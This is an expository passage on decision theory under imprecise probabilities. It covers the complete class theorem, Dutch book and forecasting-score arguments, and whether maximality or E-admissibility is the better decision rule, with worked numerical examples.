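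Duanmu and Roy survey statisticians' attempts to restore the connection. Some restrict the problem, for example to a closed and bounded set of states with continuous losses. Others allow limits of Bayes procedures, or "improper" priors whose total weight is infinite. But Charles Stein showed that when several means are unknown, a limit of Bayes procedures can be inadmissible. Duanmu and colleagues need no such restrictions on the problem if lotteries over procedures are available, but their priors can include infinitesimal probabilities.

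An infinite menu can also have no admissible options for the theorem to apply to. For example, if a person may take any sure payment below 1, but not 1 itself, every payment is worse than some larger available one, so none is admissible.

These complications don't affect the finite examples in the dispute about imprecise probabilities, but they matter if someone applies the theorem to beliefs about every possible future of the world, where the states and options may both be infinite.

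### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that every option has a utility in every state. These utilities completely rank the possible results within each state, but they don't completely rank the options themselves. In Demski's example, the proof still applies to someone who can't compare an option with utilities (1,10) to one with utilities (10,1). The objection that the theorem assumes complete preferences is therefore right about results within a state, but the theorem still applies to a person who has exact utilities and a credal set.

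The utilities don't need a common scale across states, because dominance involves only comparisons within a state. If we double every utility in state 1, the options (1,10), (10,1) and (6,6) become (2,10), (20,1) and (12,6), and the dominance relations stay the same. But the third option now maximizes expected utility when the probability of state 1 is between 2/7 and 5/13 (about 0.29 to 0.38), instead of between 4/9 and 5/9. The weights in the theorem can therefore be read as probabilities of the states only once something else has fixed the scale.

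Demski points out that the same proof applies if the states stand for people and the options for collective choices. It then shows that any choice that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and here nobody would interpret the weights as beliefs. This result is close to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi used to defend utilitarianism.

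The second assumption is that lotteries with known chances are available and that a lottery's value in a state is the average of the utilities it might yield there. If the person in Demski's example can't toss a coin, (2,2) is undominated even though no probability function makes it best. The theorem therefore assumes expected utility for lotteries with known chances and extends it to states whose probabilities are unknown.

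The third is that the problem is fixed. The theorem concerns one set of states and one menu, and the person's choice must not affect which state is true. If a person faces two separate menus, the theorem provides a function for each choice, and the two may differ. The theorem can cover a longer problem if each option is a complete plan, as in the urn example, where a procedure settles the answer for every colour in advance. A single function then supports the whole plan.

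### Demski's case for the theorem

Demski prefers the complete class theorem to Dutch book arguments and money pumps because both of those rely on hypothetical games. A Dutch book argument treats a belief as a willingness to bet, but a person can have beliefs and no interest in betting. In a money pump, a person pays for a series of trades that leads back to where they started. This treats a preference as a willingness to pay, and assumes that the person won't notice the mounting cost. Demski sees no reason to make real decisions consistent with what one would do in an imaginary game if only the consequences of a decision matter.

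The complete class theorem concerns the decision a person actually faces. Someone can use it to help that person rather than exploit them: a person about to take (2,2) can toss a coin between the other two options and improve their prospects in every state. The economist Charles Manski shares Demski's distrust of hypothetical choices but also dismisses the complete class theorem, which Demski thinks meets Manski's concerns almost exactly. Demski still finds betting arguments useful in practice, since imaginary bets can help people put numbers on their beliefs.

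This is a real advantage if the coin toss is available. But replacing an inadmissible option with an admissible one is not always an improvement because, as Rougier warns, the admissible one need not dominate the other. For instance, (1,10) is admissible and (2,2) is not, but a person who switches from (2,2) to (1,10) is worse off in state 1. They need to find the option that dominates theirs, which is easy with three options but can be hard in statistics.

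Demski also sketches how to weaken the theorem's assumptions. The usual statement assumes probabilities of observations, such as the chance that a thermometer is wrong. Demski removes these by making the error part of the state, so a true temperature of zero read as one is a different state from a true temperature of zero read as zero.

Deriving numerical utilities takes more work. Demski begins with only a ranking within each state and obtains utilities from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives them from conditions on preferences between lotteries. Demski then weakens these conditions. One of them, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which is preferred. Demski argues that independence follows from admissibility if the results of coin tosses are part of the state. The coin tosses then replace probabilities that the proof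 had assumed. Demski also drops the continuity condition using a theorem by Marcus Pivato, but this allows some infinite utilities.

The sketch reduces what the theorem assumes, but dominance alone is not enough. Once the coin's result is part of the state, the toss between (1,10) and (10,1) no longer dominates (2,2), because the toss yields 1 in some states. To still rank the toss above (2,2), the person must already prefer an even chance of 1 or 10 to a sure 2, which is very plausible for a coin but is a judgement about chances.

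### A weak test

Admissibility is also easy to achieve. Suppose a person's credal set gives X a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. They can take a sure payment of 60, or a bet that pays 100 if X is false and nothing if X is true, with all amounts in units of utility. The bet is admissible because it pays more than 60 if X is false. But its expected utility is 50 when p(X) is 0.5 and falls to 30 when p(X) is 0.7, so the payment has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set, and maximality forbids the bet.

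The complete class theorem gives no reason to reject the bet. If X is false, the bet yields 100, which is more than the payment or any lottery between the bet and the payment would yield, so the bet is admissible. As the theorem requires, the bet is best on some probability functions, namely those that give X a probability of at most 0.4, but none of these is in the person's credal set.

The same is true of someone with a precise probability of 0.6 for X. By their own beliefs the bet is worth 40 and the payment is worth 60, yet the bet passes. The theorem links an admissible option to some probability function, which need not match the person's beliefs. Maximality and E-admissibility are stricter than the theorem here, because they use only the probability functions that the person actually has.

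A commenter on Demski's post makes a similar point with Nash bargaining, a method for dividing the gains from an agreement. The outcome maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but the parties don't reach it by choosing weights and maximizing the sum. The commenter concludes that the theorem shows how to rationalize a choice, not how the choice was or should be made, and Demski largely agrees. This leaves open whether the theorem supports precise beliefs.

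The number of options the test excludes depends on which states are listed. In the urn problem, it eliminates four of the eight procedures. But an option is admissible whenever it is strictly better than every other option in at least one state, so a long enough list can make almost any option admissible. Paying a stranger £1,000 for an ordinary-looking pebble is admissible if the list includes a state in which the pebble contains a diamond worth a fortune and the stranger won't sell it for less.

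## Do Dutch books and forecasting scores tell against imprecise probabilities?

Dutch book arguments count against imprecise probabilities only if a person must buy and sell each bet at the same price. Someone whose highest buying price is below their lowest selling price can avoid sure loss even if their credal set has many members. Forecasting scores raise a different problem, because no ordinary score gives a person with an interval of probabilities a reason to report it honestly. Both tests go back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who used them to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

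### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

Suppose someone will pay 0.6 for a bet that yields 1 if X occurs, and 0.6 for a bet that yields 1 if X doesn't occur. The two bets together cost 1.2 and exactly one of them wins, so the person loses 0.2 whatever happens.

Lower prices don't help if the person sells as readily as they buy. If they price each bet at 0.4, someone else can buy both from them for 0.8. The person must then pay out 1, so they again lose 0.2. They avoid a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

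De Finetti's theorem generalizes the example. Let P(E) be the person's price for a bet that yields 1 if the event E occurs, and suppose they will trade any number of such bets in either direction. If they hold s₁ units of the bet on E₁, s₂ units of the bet on E₂ and so on, where a negative number means that they have sold the bet, their gain is

G = s₁(E₁ − P(E₁)) + … + sₙ(Eₙ − P(Eₙ)),

where each event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The prices are coherent if no choice of units makes G negative in every state. According to the theorem, prices are coherent exactly when some probability function assigns those values to the events.

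Hájek proves in *Dutch Book Arguments* that prices which break the laws of probability lead to a sure loss, taking each law in turn. A person with a negative price for a bet will pay someone to take it, and can never get the money back. A person who prices a certain event below 1 will sell a bet that is sure to pay 1 for less than it pays, and one who prices it above 1 will overpay for such a bet. The remaining law concerns two events that can't both occur. A bet that at least one of them occurs pays the same as separate bets on each, taken together, so if the prices differ, the person can end up buying the more expensive version and selling the cheaper one.

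The converse is that coherent prices never lead to a sure loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955. If every price equals the event's probability under some function p, each term of the gain G has an expected value of zero under p, and so does G. G therefore can't be negative in every state, because its expected value would then be negative. Hájek stresses that the argument needs the converse too, because if everyone faced sure losses, facing them would be no reason to change one's beliefs.

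### Separate prices for buying and selling

The theorem yields a single probability for each event because it assumes a single price for each bet. Hájek explicitly assumes that a person's highest buying price is also their lowest selling price. Someone whose credal set gives X probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 has no obvious reason to accept this assumption. They might buy a bet on X for up to 0.4, sell one for 0.6 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

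| Trade | Gain if X | Gain if not X |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a bet on X for 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Sell a bet on X for 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

No combination of these trades loses in both states. If the person buys m bets and sells n, they gain 0.6m − 0.4n if X occurs and 0.6n − 0.4m if it doesn't. These amounts add up to 0.2(m + n), which can't be negative, so they can't both be losses. Buying for less than 0.4 or selling for more than 0.6 only improves the person's position. The proof also covers bets against X, since buying one for 0.4 has the same results as selling a bet on X for 0.6.

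The statistician C. A. B. Smith developed the theory of separate prices in 1961, and Peter Williams and Peter Walley later extended it. Their central result is that a person's highest buying prices avoid sure loss exactly when there is at least one probability function p such that

price of f ≤ EU(f, p) for every bet f that the person has priced.

A selling price counts here as a buying price for the opposite side. One direction is easy to prove. If a probability function p respects all the prices, every purchase has a non-negative expected gain under p. Every combination of purchases then does too, so none can lose in every state. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes the idea in terms of caution, since prices more cautious than a probability function's own are at least as safe.

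The other direction uses a separating hyperplane, as in the proof of the complete class theorem. If the prices avoid sure loss, no available combination of purchases loses in every state, so a hyperplane separates the available combinations from those that would lose in every state. The hyperplane again gives a probability function, under which no acceptable purchase has a negative expected gain. So no buying price is higher than the expected value of the bet.

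In the example, the functions consistent with both prices are those that give X a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which is the credal set the person started with. If the two prices for X converge, the set shrinks until only one value of p(X) remains. So de Finetti's theorem is a special case of a theorem about sets, much as expected utility maximization is a special case of maximality.

Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2017), in *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions*, show that the conditions are closely related. Each requires a total gain to be non-negative in at least one state, but they differ in which trades the total may include. De Finetti's condition allows positive or negative units of each trade. With separate buying and selling prices, avoiding sure loss allows only positive units, because each price commits a person to trade in one direction. An intermediate condition, also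 called coherence, allows negative units of one trade.

Miranda illustrates the intermediate condition with a game-show contestant who will draw a ball from an urn. In thousands of euros, prize A pays 10 for green, 5 for red and nothing for black, while prize B pays nothing for green, 5 for red and 9 for black. The contestant would pay 5 for A but would not sell B for less than 6. These prices avoid sure loss but are inconsistent. Buying A for 5 yields a net 5, 0 or −5 for green, red or black respectively. Selling B for 5 yields 5, 0 or −4, which is at least as good for every colour, so the contestant ought to accept 5 for B as well. Williams proved that prices are coherent in this sense exactly when each is the lowest expected value of the bet across some set of probability functions. A person who takes their buying prices from a credal set therefore meets this stricter condition too.

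Avoiding Dutch books is easy. Hájek points out that someone who never pays more than 0 for a bet with a prize of 1, and never sells one for less than 1, is immune to every Dutch book. That person could be ignoring excellent evidence about everything. Safety from sure loss shows that a person's beliefs are consistent, but it's no evidence that they have the right degree of precision.

De Finetti made only a few remarks about imprecise probabilities. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, describe these remarks as mostly critical, but add that he knew the theory only in its early stages. Zappia and co-authors, in *De Finetti and Savage on the normative relevance of imprecise reasoning*, argue that both de Finetti and Savage admitted that an interval of initial probabilities can sometimes be appropriate, and not just because probabilities are hard to measure.

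### Acceptable bets and permitted bets

Seidenfeld (2015) observes in *Three degrees of Imprecise Probability Theory* that maximality, E-admissibility and maximin all exclude sure loss. If a package of bets loses in every state and a person may decline it, declining has higher expected utility under every probability function in the credal set, so none of the three rules permits accepting the package.

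However, this protects the person only when they consider the bets as a package. Maximality permits a purchase if at least one function in the set makes it no worse than declining, so with p(X) between 0.4 and 0.6 it permits paying 0.55 for a bet on X and also permits paying 0.55 for a bet against X. Someone who considered each offer separately could buy both and lose 0.1 for certain. The proof of safety covers a more careful person, who buys only if every function in the set makes buying at least as good as declining. Money pumps and a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga raise the question of whether maximality needs an extra principle to prevent such sequences.

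### Refusing both sides of a bet

Defenders of precise probabilities can reply that a rational person should always be willing to take one side of a bet or the other. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, examines this premise in a version of the Dutch book theorem by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Halpern derives the laws of probability from four conditions on preferences between bets:

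- **Dominance:** a set of bets that pays at least as much in every state is at least as good.
- **Transitivity:** if one set is at least as good as another, and that one at least as good as a third, the one is at least as good as the third.
- **Package:** if each bet in a list is at least as good as its counterpart in another list, the whole list is at least as good as the other.
- **Complementarity:** for any bet at any price, either the bet is at least as good as its opposite side, or the reverse.

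Bradley accepts all of these except Complementarity. Complementarity is weaker than completeness, because it compares a bet only with the opposite side of the same bet, but Bradley still finds it too strong when a person doesn't know the chances.

In one version of Ellsberg's urn, 30 of the 100 marbles are red and the rest are yellow or blue. A very cautious person might refuse to pay anything for a bet on yellow, because there may be no yellow marbles. Under complementarity, they must then pay almost 1 for a bet against yellow. The same goes for blue. If they pay 0.9 to bet against yellow, 0.9 to bet against blue and 0.6 to bet against red, which is a good price because 70 marbles are not red, the three bets cost 2.4. Whatever colour is drawn, exactly two of the bets win, paying 1 each, so the person loses 0.4.

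Bradley's diagnosis relies on Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence, meaning how far it favours one side, and its weight, meaning how much of it there is. Someone who declines to bet on yellow because the evidence suggests that yellow is unlikely should be glad to bet against it, but someone who declines because they have hardly any evidence has no more reason to bet against yellow than to bet on it. Bradley proves that without Complementarity the other conditions still constrain a person's bets. For instance, their highest buying price for a bet that one of two incompatible events occurs must be at least the sum of their highest buying prices for bets on each event.

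Bradley agrees that a person forced to take one side of every bet would have to obey the laws of probability or face a Dutch book. But the prices they gave might not reflect their beliefs. For example, if the only prices allowed were 0 and 1, they would have to treat every event as certainly true or certainly false to avoid a Dutch book, but nobody would infer that they were certain about everything.

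This is a good answer to the claim that forced bets reveal precise beliefs, but it is less helpful to someone who really is forced to choose. A doctor who must either operate now or wait can't decline both. But the doctor can choose one without preferring it, and maximality may permit both. Problems arise only if the doctor makes many such choices without considering their combined effect.

Refusing both sides of a bet can also mean missing a certain profit. In the same urn problem, suppose the cautious person can buy bets on yellow and blue for 0.1 each and a bet on red for 0.3. The three bets cost 0.5 in total and exactly one of them will pay 1, so buying all three guarantees a profit of 0.5. Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech book". But the cautious person is unwilling to pay anything for the bets on yellow or blue and so misses the profit, which seems as foolish as accepting a certain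 loss.

Bradley answers that the person will take all three bets if they can have them together, because the package yields 0.5 in every state and so dominates refusing. The credal set supports the same choice, since every probability function in it that makes yellow unlikely makes blue likely. The separate ranges for yellow and blue, which both run from 0 to 0.7, omit this connection, so Bradley warns against treating them as the whole of the person's beliefs.

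The cautious person would thus pay up to 1 for the package, but only 0.3 in total for the bets one at a time. A highest buying price is not a valuation, so this difference does not show the fault that Frank Ramsey and Brian Skyrms thought a Dutch book dramatizes, which is valuing the same thing differently under different descriptions. To sell the bets one at a time, the person would want at least 0.7 for yellow, 0.7 for blue and 0.3 for red, or 1.7 in total. The value of the package lies between the two totals, as it should.

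The reply doesn't help a person who gets the offers one by one without knowing that more are coming. If they refuse the yellow bet and then the blue one, they miss the profit. A person with precise probabilities of 0.35 for yellow and for blue would have bought both bets, even without knowing about the package. That is an advantage of precision, though the same person would also have paid 0.3 for the yellow bet alone, when the urn might contain no yellow marbles.

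### Forecasts instead of prices

De Finetti also proposed a test without any trading, partly because people have reasons to misstate their prices. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, describe a bookmaker who must post a price for bets on X, facing a gambler who already knows whether X is true. The gambler buys if X is true and sells if it is false. If the bookmaker thinks X has a probability of 0.7 and posts that price, their expected loss per bet is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If they post a price of 1 instead, they lose only when X is false, and their expected loss falls to 0.3, so they do better by misstating their probability. If they can set separate buying and selling prices, they can buy at 0 and sell at 1, which guarantees no loss or gain but reveals nothing about what they believe.

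In de Finetti's alternative, a person announces a forecast for each event and receives a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared loss from the earlier coin-toss example. The forecasts fail the test if some other set would have a lower total penalty in every state.

If someone forecasts 0.6 for X and 0.6 for not X, one forecast misses by 0.4 and the other by 0.6 whether or not X occurs, so the total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Forecasting 0.5 for each would have reduced the penalty to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either state. De Finetti proved that a set of numbers passes this test as forecasts exactly when it passes the Dutch book test as prices for both buying and selling.

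As in the coin example, the best forecast is the person's own probability. If that is p and they announce q, their expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p and higher for every other q. A score with this property is strictly proper.

Forecasts of 0.4 for X and 0.4 for not X have a total penalty of 0.52 too. These are the safe buying prices of the person whose probabilities for X run from 0.4 to 0.6, so prices that are safe for betting can fail as forecasts. The person isn't at fault, because they have no reason to announce their buying prices as forecasts. But the failure shows that the test assumes something like Complementarity, since a forecaster must announce one number for X, whereas a bettor can decline to trade at 0.5.

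### Can a score reward an honest interval?

An obvious remedy is to let people announce an interval and score that. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane tried this in 2012, using a version of the Brier score for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. Their result, as stated in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2026), is that no continuous score with real-valued penalties is strictly proper for probability intervals.

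We can see the difficulty by trying to choose a penalty for the interval from 0 to 1, which is the honest report of someone with no idea whether X will occur. Suppose the penalty for an exact forecast is still the Brier score, so that a forecast of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not X occurs.

- If the interval costs 0.3 in either state, the person with no idea does better in both states by announcing 0.5.
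- If it costs 0.2, a person whose probability is exactly 0.5 does better in both states by professing to have no idea.
- If it costs 0.25, neither person has any reason to prefer the honest report to the other one.

Giving the interval different penalties in the two states doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the interval's penalty is u if X occurs and v if it doesn't. An exact forecast of q has penalties of (1 − q)² and q², whose square roots add up to 1. If √u + √v is also 1, the interval has the same penalties as some exact forecast. If the sum is greater than 1, some exact forecast has a penalty at least as low in both states and lower in one. If the sum is less than 1, the interval has a lower penalty in both states than some exact forecast, and people with that exact probability should pretend to be imprecise. The same reasoning applies to narrower intervals, such as 0.4 to 0.6.

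The obstacle is that a single penalty has to reward both being near the truth and admitting how little one knows. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane solved this problem for people who choose by maximin, using a lexicographic score, in which a further penalty counts only when the main penalties tie.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the impossibility theorem to argue that two of Joyce's views can't both be right. He defends imprecise probabilities, and he also holds that beliefs are rational or irrational because of their accuracy, meaning their closeness to the truth. These views do conflict if a measure of accuracy has to be strictly proper, so that anyone with a rational state of belief expects it to be the most accurate. But the conflict doesn't settle which view to give up. Someone who was never convinced that accuracy alone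 makes beliefs rational can accept the theorem and keep the credal set. They can read it as a result about incentives, which shows that no fixed schedule of penalties will lead everyone to report their interval honestly.

### What choices reveal about a credal set

Schervish and colleagues return to the ordinary Brier score, with exact forecasts, and ask which forecasts each decision rule permits. Suppose a person knows that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6 but has no opinion about which. The table shows the amount, (q − p)², by which each forecast's expected penalty exceeds the lowest possible one.

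| Forecast of heads | Excess penalty if p = 0.4 | Excess penalty if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 |

E-admissibility permits only 0.4 and 0.6, the probabilities in the credal set. Maximality permits every forecast from 0.4 to 0.6, because no single forecast beats any of these on both functions. It rejects 0.3, which 0.4 beats on both. Schervish and colleagues prove that, for any one event, E-admissibility permits exactly the probabilities in the set, while maximality also permits every forecast between them and any endpoints the set lacks.

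A forecast chosen by maximin reveals much less about the person's beliefs. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25 whatever the probability of heads, and every other forecast has a higher expected penalty on one of the two functions. So the person announces 0.5, as would a maximin forecaster whose probabilities ran from 0.1 to 0.9 or someone with a precise probability of 0.5. The forecast also depends on the score. Schervish and colleagues give another strictly proper score under which the same maximin forecaster, with the same beliefs, would announce about 0.577.

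These results show that people with different beliefs can make the same forecast, and that a person can change their forecast without changing their beliefs. Even under E-admissibility, an observer who sees a single forecast of 0.4 learns only that 0.4 was permitted. To recover the person's set of probabilities, the observer needs to know every forecast the person would have been willing to make.

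Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, argue that a forecaster can't settle on a report alone without discarding the uncertainty it is supposed to convey. The people who will use the forecast should therefore tell the forecaster how they intend to resolve the disagreement between probabilities, for example by preparing for the worst case. Singh and colleagues also note that the earlier impossibility results apply to deterministic scores, and they present a framework without that restriction, in which the forecaster scores best by reporting honestly.

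Abdellaoui and colleagues use bets to recover intervals. The usual method is to find the proportion of red balls in an urn at which a person is indifferent between betting on X and betting on red. If the person's probabilities are imprecise, this proportion depends on their attitude to imprecision as well as their beliefs. Suppose one person has probabilities for X from 0.4 to 0.6 and values a bet at three quarters of its lowest expected value plus one quarter of its highest. They will match both the bet on X and the bet against X with an urn that is 45% red. A person whose probabilities run from 0.45 to 0.55 and who considers only the lowest expected value will do the same.

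The solution is to make the urn imprecise too. The experimenters tell the person that at least a certain share of the balls are red and at least a certain share are blue, and nothing about the rest. They then look for an urn that makes the person indifferent between betting on X and on red, and also between betting against X and on blue. The person with the wider range picks an urn with at least 40% red and at least 40% blue, while the other picks one with at least 45% of each. Attitude no longer matters, because it affects the bet and the urn equally. The method requires complete preferences between bets and urns, so it suits someone who scores each bet by its lowest value, or by a mixture of lowest and highest, better than someone with the preferential gaps that maximality allows.

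In three experiments with real incentives, Abdellaoui and colleagues found that most of the intervals had some width, and that they were narrower when participants had more information. In one experiment, participants saw a sample of chips from a bag and then bet on the colour of the next chip. The researchers also asked them to state their intervals directly. The stated intervals were similar overall to those revealed by the bets, but tended to be wider when participants had plenty of information.

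## Does maximality permit options that no single probability supports?

If a person cannot choose lotteries over the options, maximality can permit an option that is best on no function in their credal set, and even one that is best on no probability function at all. If they can choose lotteries, and the credal set is convex and closed (it includes its boundary), then for any option that is best on no function in the set, some lottery has higher expected utility on every function in the set. Maximality therefore forbids the option, as E-admissibility does.

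### One life for certain

In August 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley gave an example about a proposition X on which a person has almost no opinion. The person's credal set includes one function that gives X a probability below 0.01 and another that gives it one above 0.99. They can choose an option that saves 100 lives if X is true, an option that saves 100 lives if X is false, or an option that saves one life for certain. The table shows the expected number of lives saved for three values of p(X).

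| Option | p(X) = 0.005 | p(X) = 0.5 | p(X) = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Bet against X | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose a bet | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without the coin, maximality permits saving the one life, because doing so is better than the bet on X at the low end of the range for p(X) and better than the bet against X at the high end. But saving the one life would be the best of the three options only if p(X) were both at most 0.01 and at least 0.99, which is impossible. E-admissibility therefore rejects it for every credal set.

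With the coin, maximality rejects it too, because the toss has an expected value of 50 lives on every probability function. The coin needn't be fair, since any lottery between the bets that gives each a chance above 1% has an expected value of more than one life. Maximality still permits choosing either bet outright, whereas maximin requires the toss.

The example doesn't depend on extreme ignorance. If p(X) ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, maximality would permit saving 45 lives for certain even though no probability in that range supports it, as with the sure payment of 0.45 in the earlier betting problem.

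Thornley was replying to Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that we understand the consequences of our actions too poorly for impartial altruism to justify preferring any action to any other. Thornley's essay won first prize in a competition for replies to this argument (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). DiGiovanni's standard for a justified preference is that the preferred action has higher expected value on every probability function in the credal set. Preferring the coin toss to saving one life meets that standard, so at least one preference is justified.

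### Why some lottery always does better

The example is an instance of a general theorem. Seidenfeld and colleagues credit a version of it to the economist David Pearce, who published it in a 1984 paper on game theory. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) credits Walley with showing that maximality and E-admissibility coincide when lotteries are available.

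We can prove it by repeating the proof of the complete class theorem with probability functions in place of states. Suppose the credal set consists of finitely many functions, p₁ to pₖ, and all their averages. Represent each option f by its k expected utilities, EU(f, p₁) to EU(f, pₖ), instead of its utilities in the states. Now take an available option u that no lottery beats on all k functions. No available point is higher than u in every coordinate, so a hyperplane separates the available points from the points that are. As before, its normal vector gives non-negative weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1, and u has the highest available value of

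w₁ × EU(f, p₁) + … + wₖ × EU(f, pₖ).

This sum is the expected utility of f under the averaged function w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ. The credal set contains that function because it is convex, so u is best under a function in the set. So if an option isn't best under any function in the set, some lottery beats it under each of p₁ to pₖ, and therefore under all their averages.

The result is stronger than the complete class theorem in one respect, because the supporting function belongs to the person's own credal set.

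A credal set with a curved boundary needs a different argument, which uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a two-player game, one player picks a lottery over the options and the other picks a function from the credal set. The first player's score is the lottery's expected utility minus that of a given option N. If N is not best on any function in the set, then for each function the best option scores more than zero. Because the set is closed, the smallest of these best scores is also more than zero. By the minimax theorem, a single lottery guarantees at least that score on every function, so it beats N on all of them.

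Including lotteries among the alternatives therefore removes the difference that Bradley noted between the two rules, which is the order of "for every function" and "there is an alternative".

Conversely, as Troffaes points out, no lottery can beat an E-admissible option on every probability function. The option is best on at least one function, and on that function no rival is worth more, so no average of rivals is either. In Troffaes's problem with six options, the rules disagree only about a sure payment of 2.35. One of the other options yields nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and another yields 3 on heads and 2 on tails. A lottery that gives the first a 20% chance and the second an 80% chance is worth 2.4 on both heads and tails, so it beats the sure payment.

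Allowing lotteries doesn't make every lottery a reasonable choice. Jansen and colleagues prove that the E-admissible lotteries are exactly those that mix options tied for best under a single probability function in the set. In Thornley's example, the two bets tie when p(X) is 0.5, so if the set includes that value, a person may toss a coin between them. If the person could also save 60 lives for certain, that would be better than either bet at 0.5, so the bets would never tie for best. Each bet would still be permissible, but tossing a coin between them would not be, because the toss saves only 50 lives in expectation.

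### Credal sets with gaps

The proof needs a convex set because the probability function that supports the option is an average of functions in the set, and a convex set contains all such averages. Suppose a person's credal set contains only two functions, which give X probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The person can save 60 lives for certain, or bet on X or against X, saving 100 lives if the bet wins and none if it loses. Maximality permits the sure 60 because neither bet has a higher expected value on both functions. But the sure 60 is not best on either function, since on each one of the bets has an expected value of 90 lives.

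This time no lottery between the bets does better than the sure option on both functions. If the chance of getting the bet on X is λ, the lottery is worth 90 − 80λ when p(X) is 0.1 and 10 + 80λ when p(X) is 0.9. These two values add up to 100, so they can't both be above 60. Maximality therefore permits the sure 60, while E-admissibility rejects it, with or without lotteries. If we add all the probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, both rules permit the sure 60, because it is the best option when p(X) is 0.5.

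Walley's version of maximality and Levi's version of E-admissibility both require convex sets of probabilities, but Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in which averaging looks like a mistake. Two medical experts disagree about whether a patient has an allergy and about tomorrow's weather. The first expert gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunshine 0.2, while the second gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both think the weather has nothing to do with the allergy. The first treatment suits patients without the allergy, and the second suits patients with it. A third option is to use the first treatment if it is cloudy and the second if it is sunny, which lowers utility by 0.01. If a treatment that works is worth 1 and one that fails is worth 0, the expected utilities are as follows.

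| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of the two functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for patients without the allergy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment for patients with the allergy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The weather plan is best under the averaged function, but that function makes sunshine evidence of an allergy, which neither expert believes. If the credal set contains only the experts' own functions, E-admissibility rejects the weather plan. Seidenfeld and colleagues regard this as the right answer, because both experts agree that the weather plan isn't the best one.

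Maximality permits the weather plan even if lotteries are available, since any lottery between the treatments is worth at most 0.50 to one of the experts. One defence of this is that each expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the weather will select the treatment they favour, so both would prefer the plan, as a compromise, to the other's choice. It is less clear that a person should seek a compromise between the functions in their own credal set than that two doctors should seek one with each other.

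### Pairwise comparisons and whole menus

When no lottery is available, the two rules can disagree even if the credal set is convex. Maximality compares an option with one rival at a time, and Seidenfeld and colleagues argue that this loses information. Suppose p(X) runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and the menu again contains the two bets and a sure payment. Payments of 0.4 and 0.5 are both permissible against either bet alone, so pairwise comparisons with the bets do not distinguish them. But when both bets are available, the payment of 0.5 is best if p(X) is 0.5, while the payment of 0.4 is never best. Levi calls options like the 0.4 payment "second worst", and Seidenfeld and colleagues call options like the 0.5 payment "second best". They distinguish the two kinds of option by using choice functions, which cover whole menus.

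Their argument that a rational person must reject the payment of 0.4 extends de Finetti's standard for betting prices to other decisions. If an option is not best under any probability function, it is worse than some lottery by at least a fixed amount in every state, so a person should reject it when that lottery is available. The mixing condition then requires the person to reject the option even when the lottery is not available.

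Besides rejecting the mixing condition, Bradley gives a positive argument for maximality. Anyone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be willing to choose steak when all three are on the menu. Maximality always meets this requirement, which Bradley calls union consistency, but E-admissibility doesn't always meet it. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. One bet wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and another loses £5 on heads and wins £10 on tails. E-admissibility permits a person to decline either bet if it is the only one on offer, but not to decline both when they could take either.

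The restaurant comparison is a poor guide to this case. A person may decline the bet on heads because heads may be unlikely, but if it is, the bet on tails is a good one. So their reason for declining each bet is a reason for taking the other. The expected values of the two bets add up to £5 on every function, so at least one bet is worth £2.50 or more. This gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility without relying on the mixing condition or imaginary coins. Defenders of maximality can answer that if no function in the set is the right one, permission to decline both bets needn't depend on any single function.

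Bradley adds that E-admissibility doesn't help where maximality seems most permissive. In the earlier example of a coin with unknown bias, if the ten-heads bet pays an extra penny whatever happens, both rules permit choosing it over the bet on a single toss, because it is slightly better if the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails. Bradley concludes that maximality is hard to improve on, since all stricter rules have some flaw.

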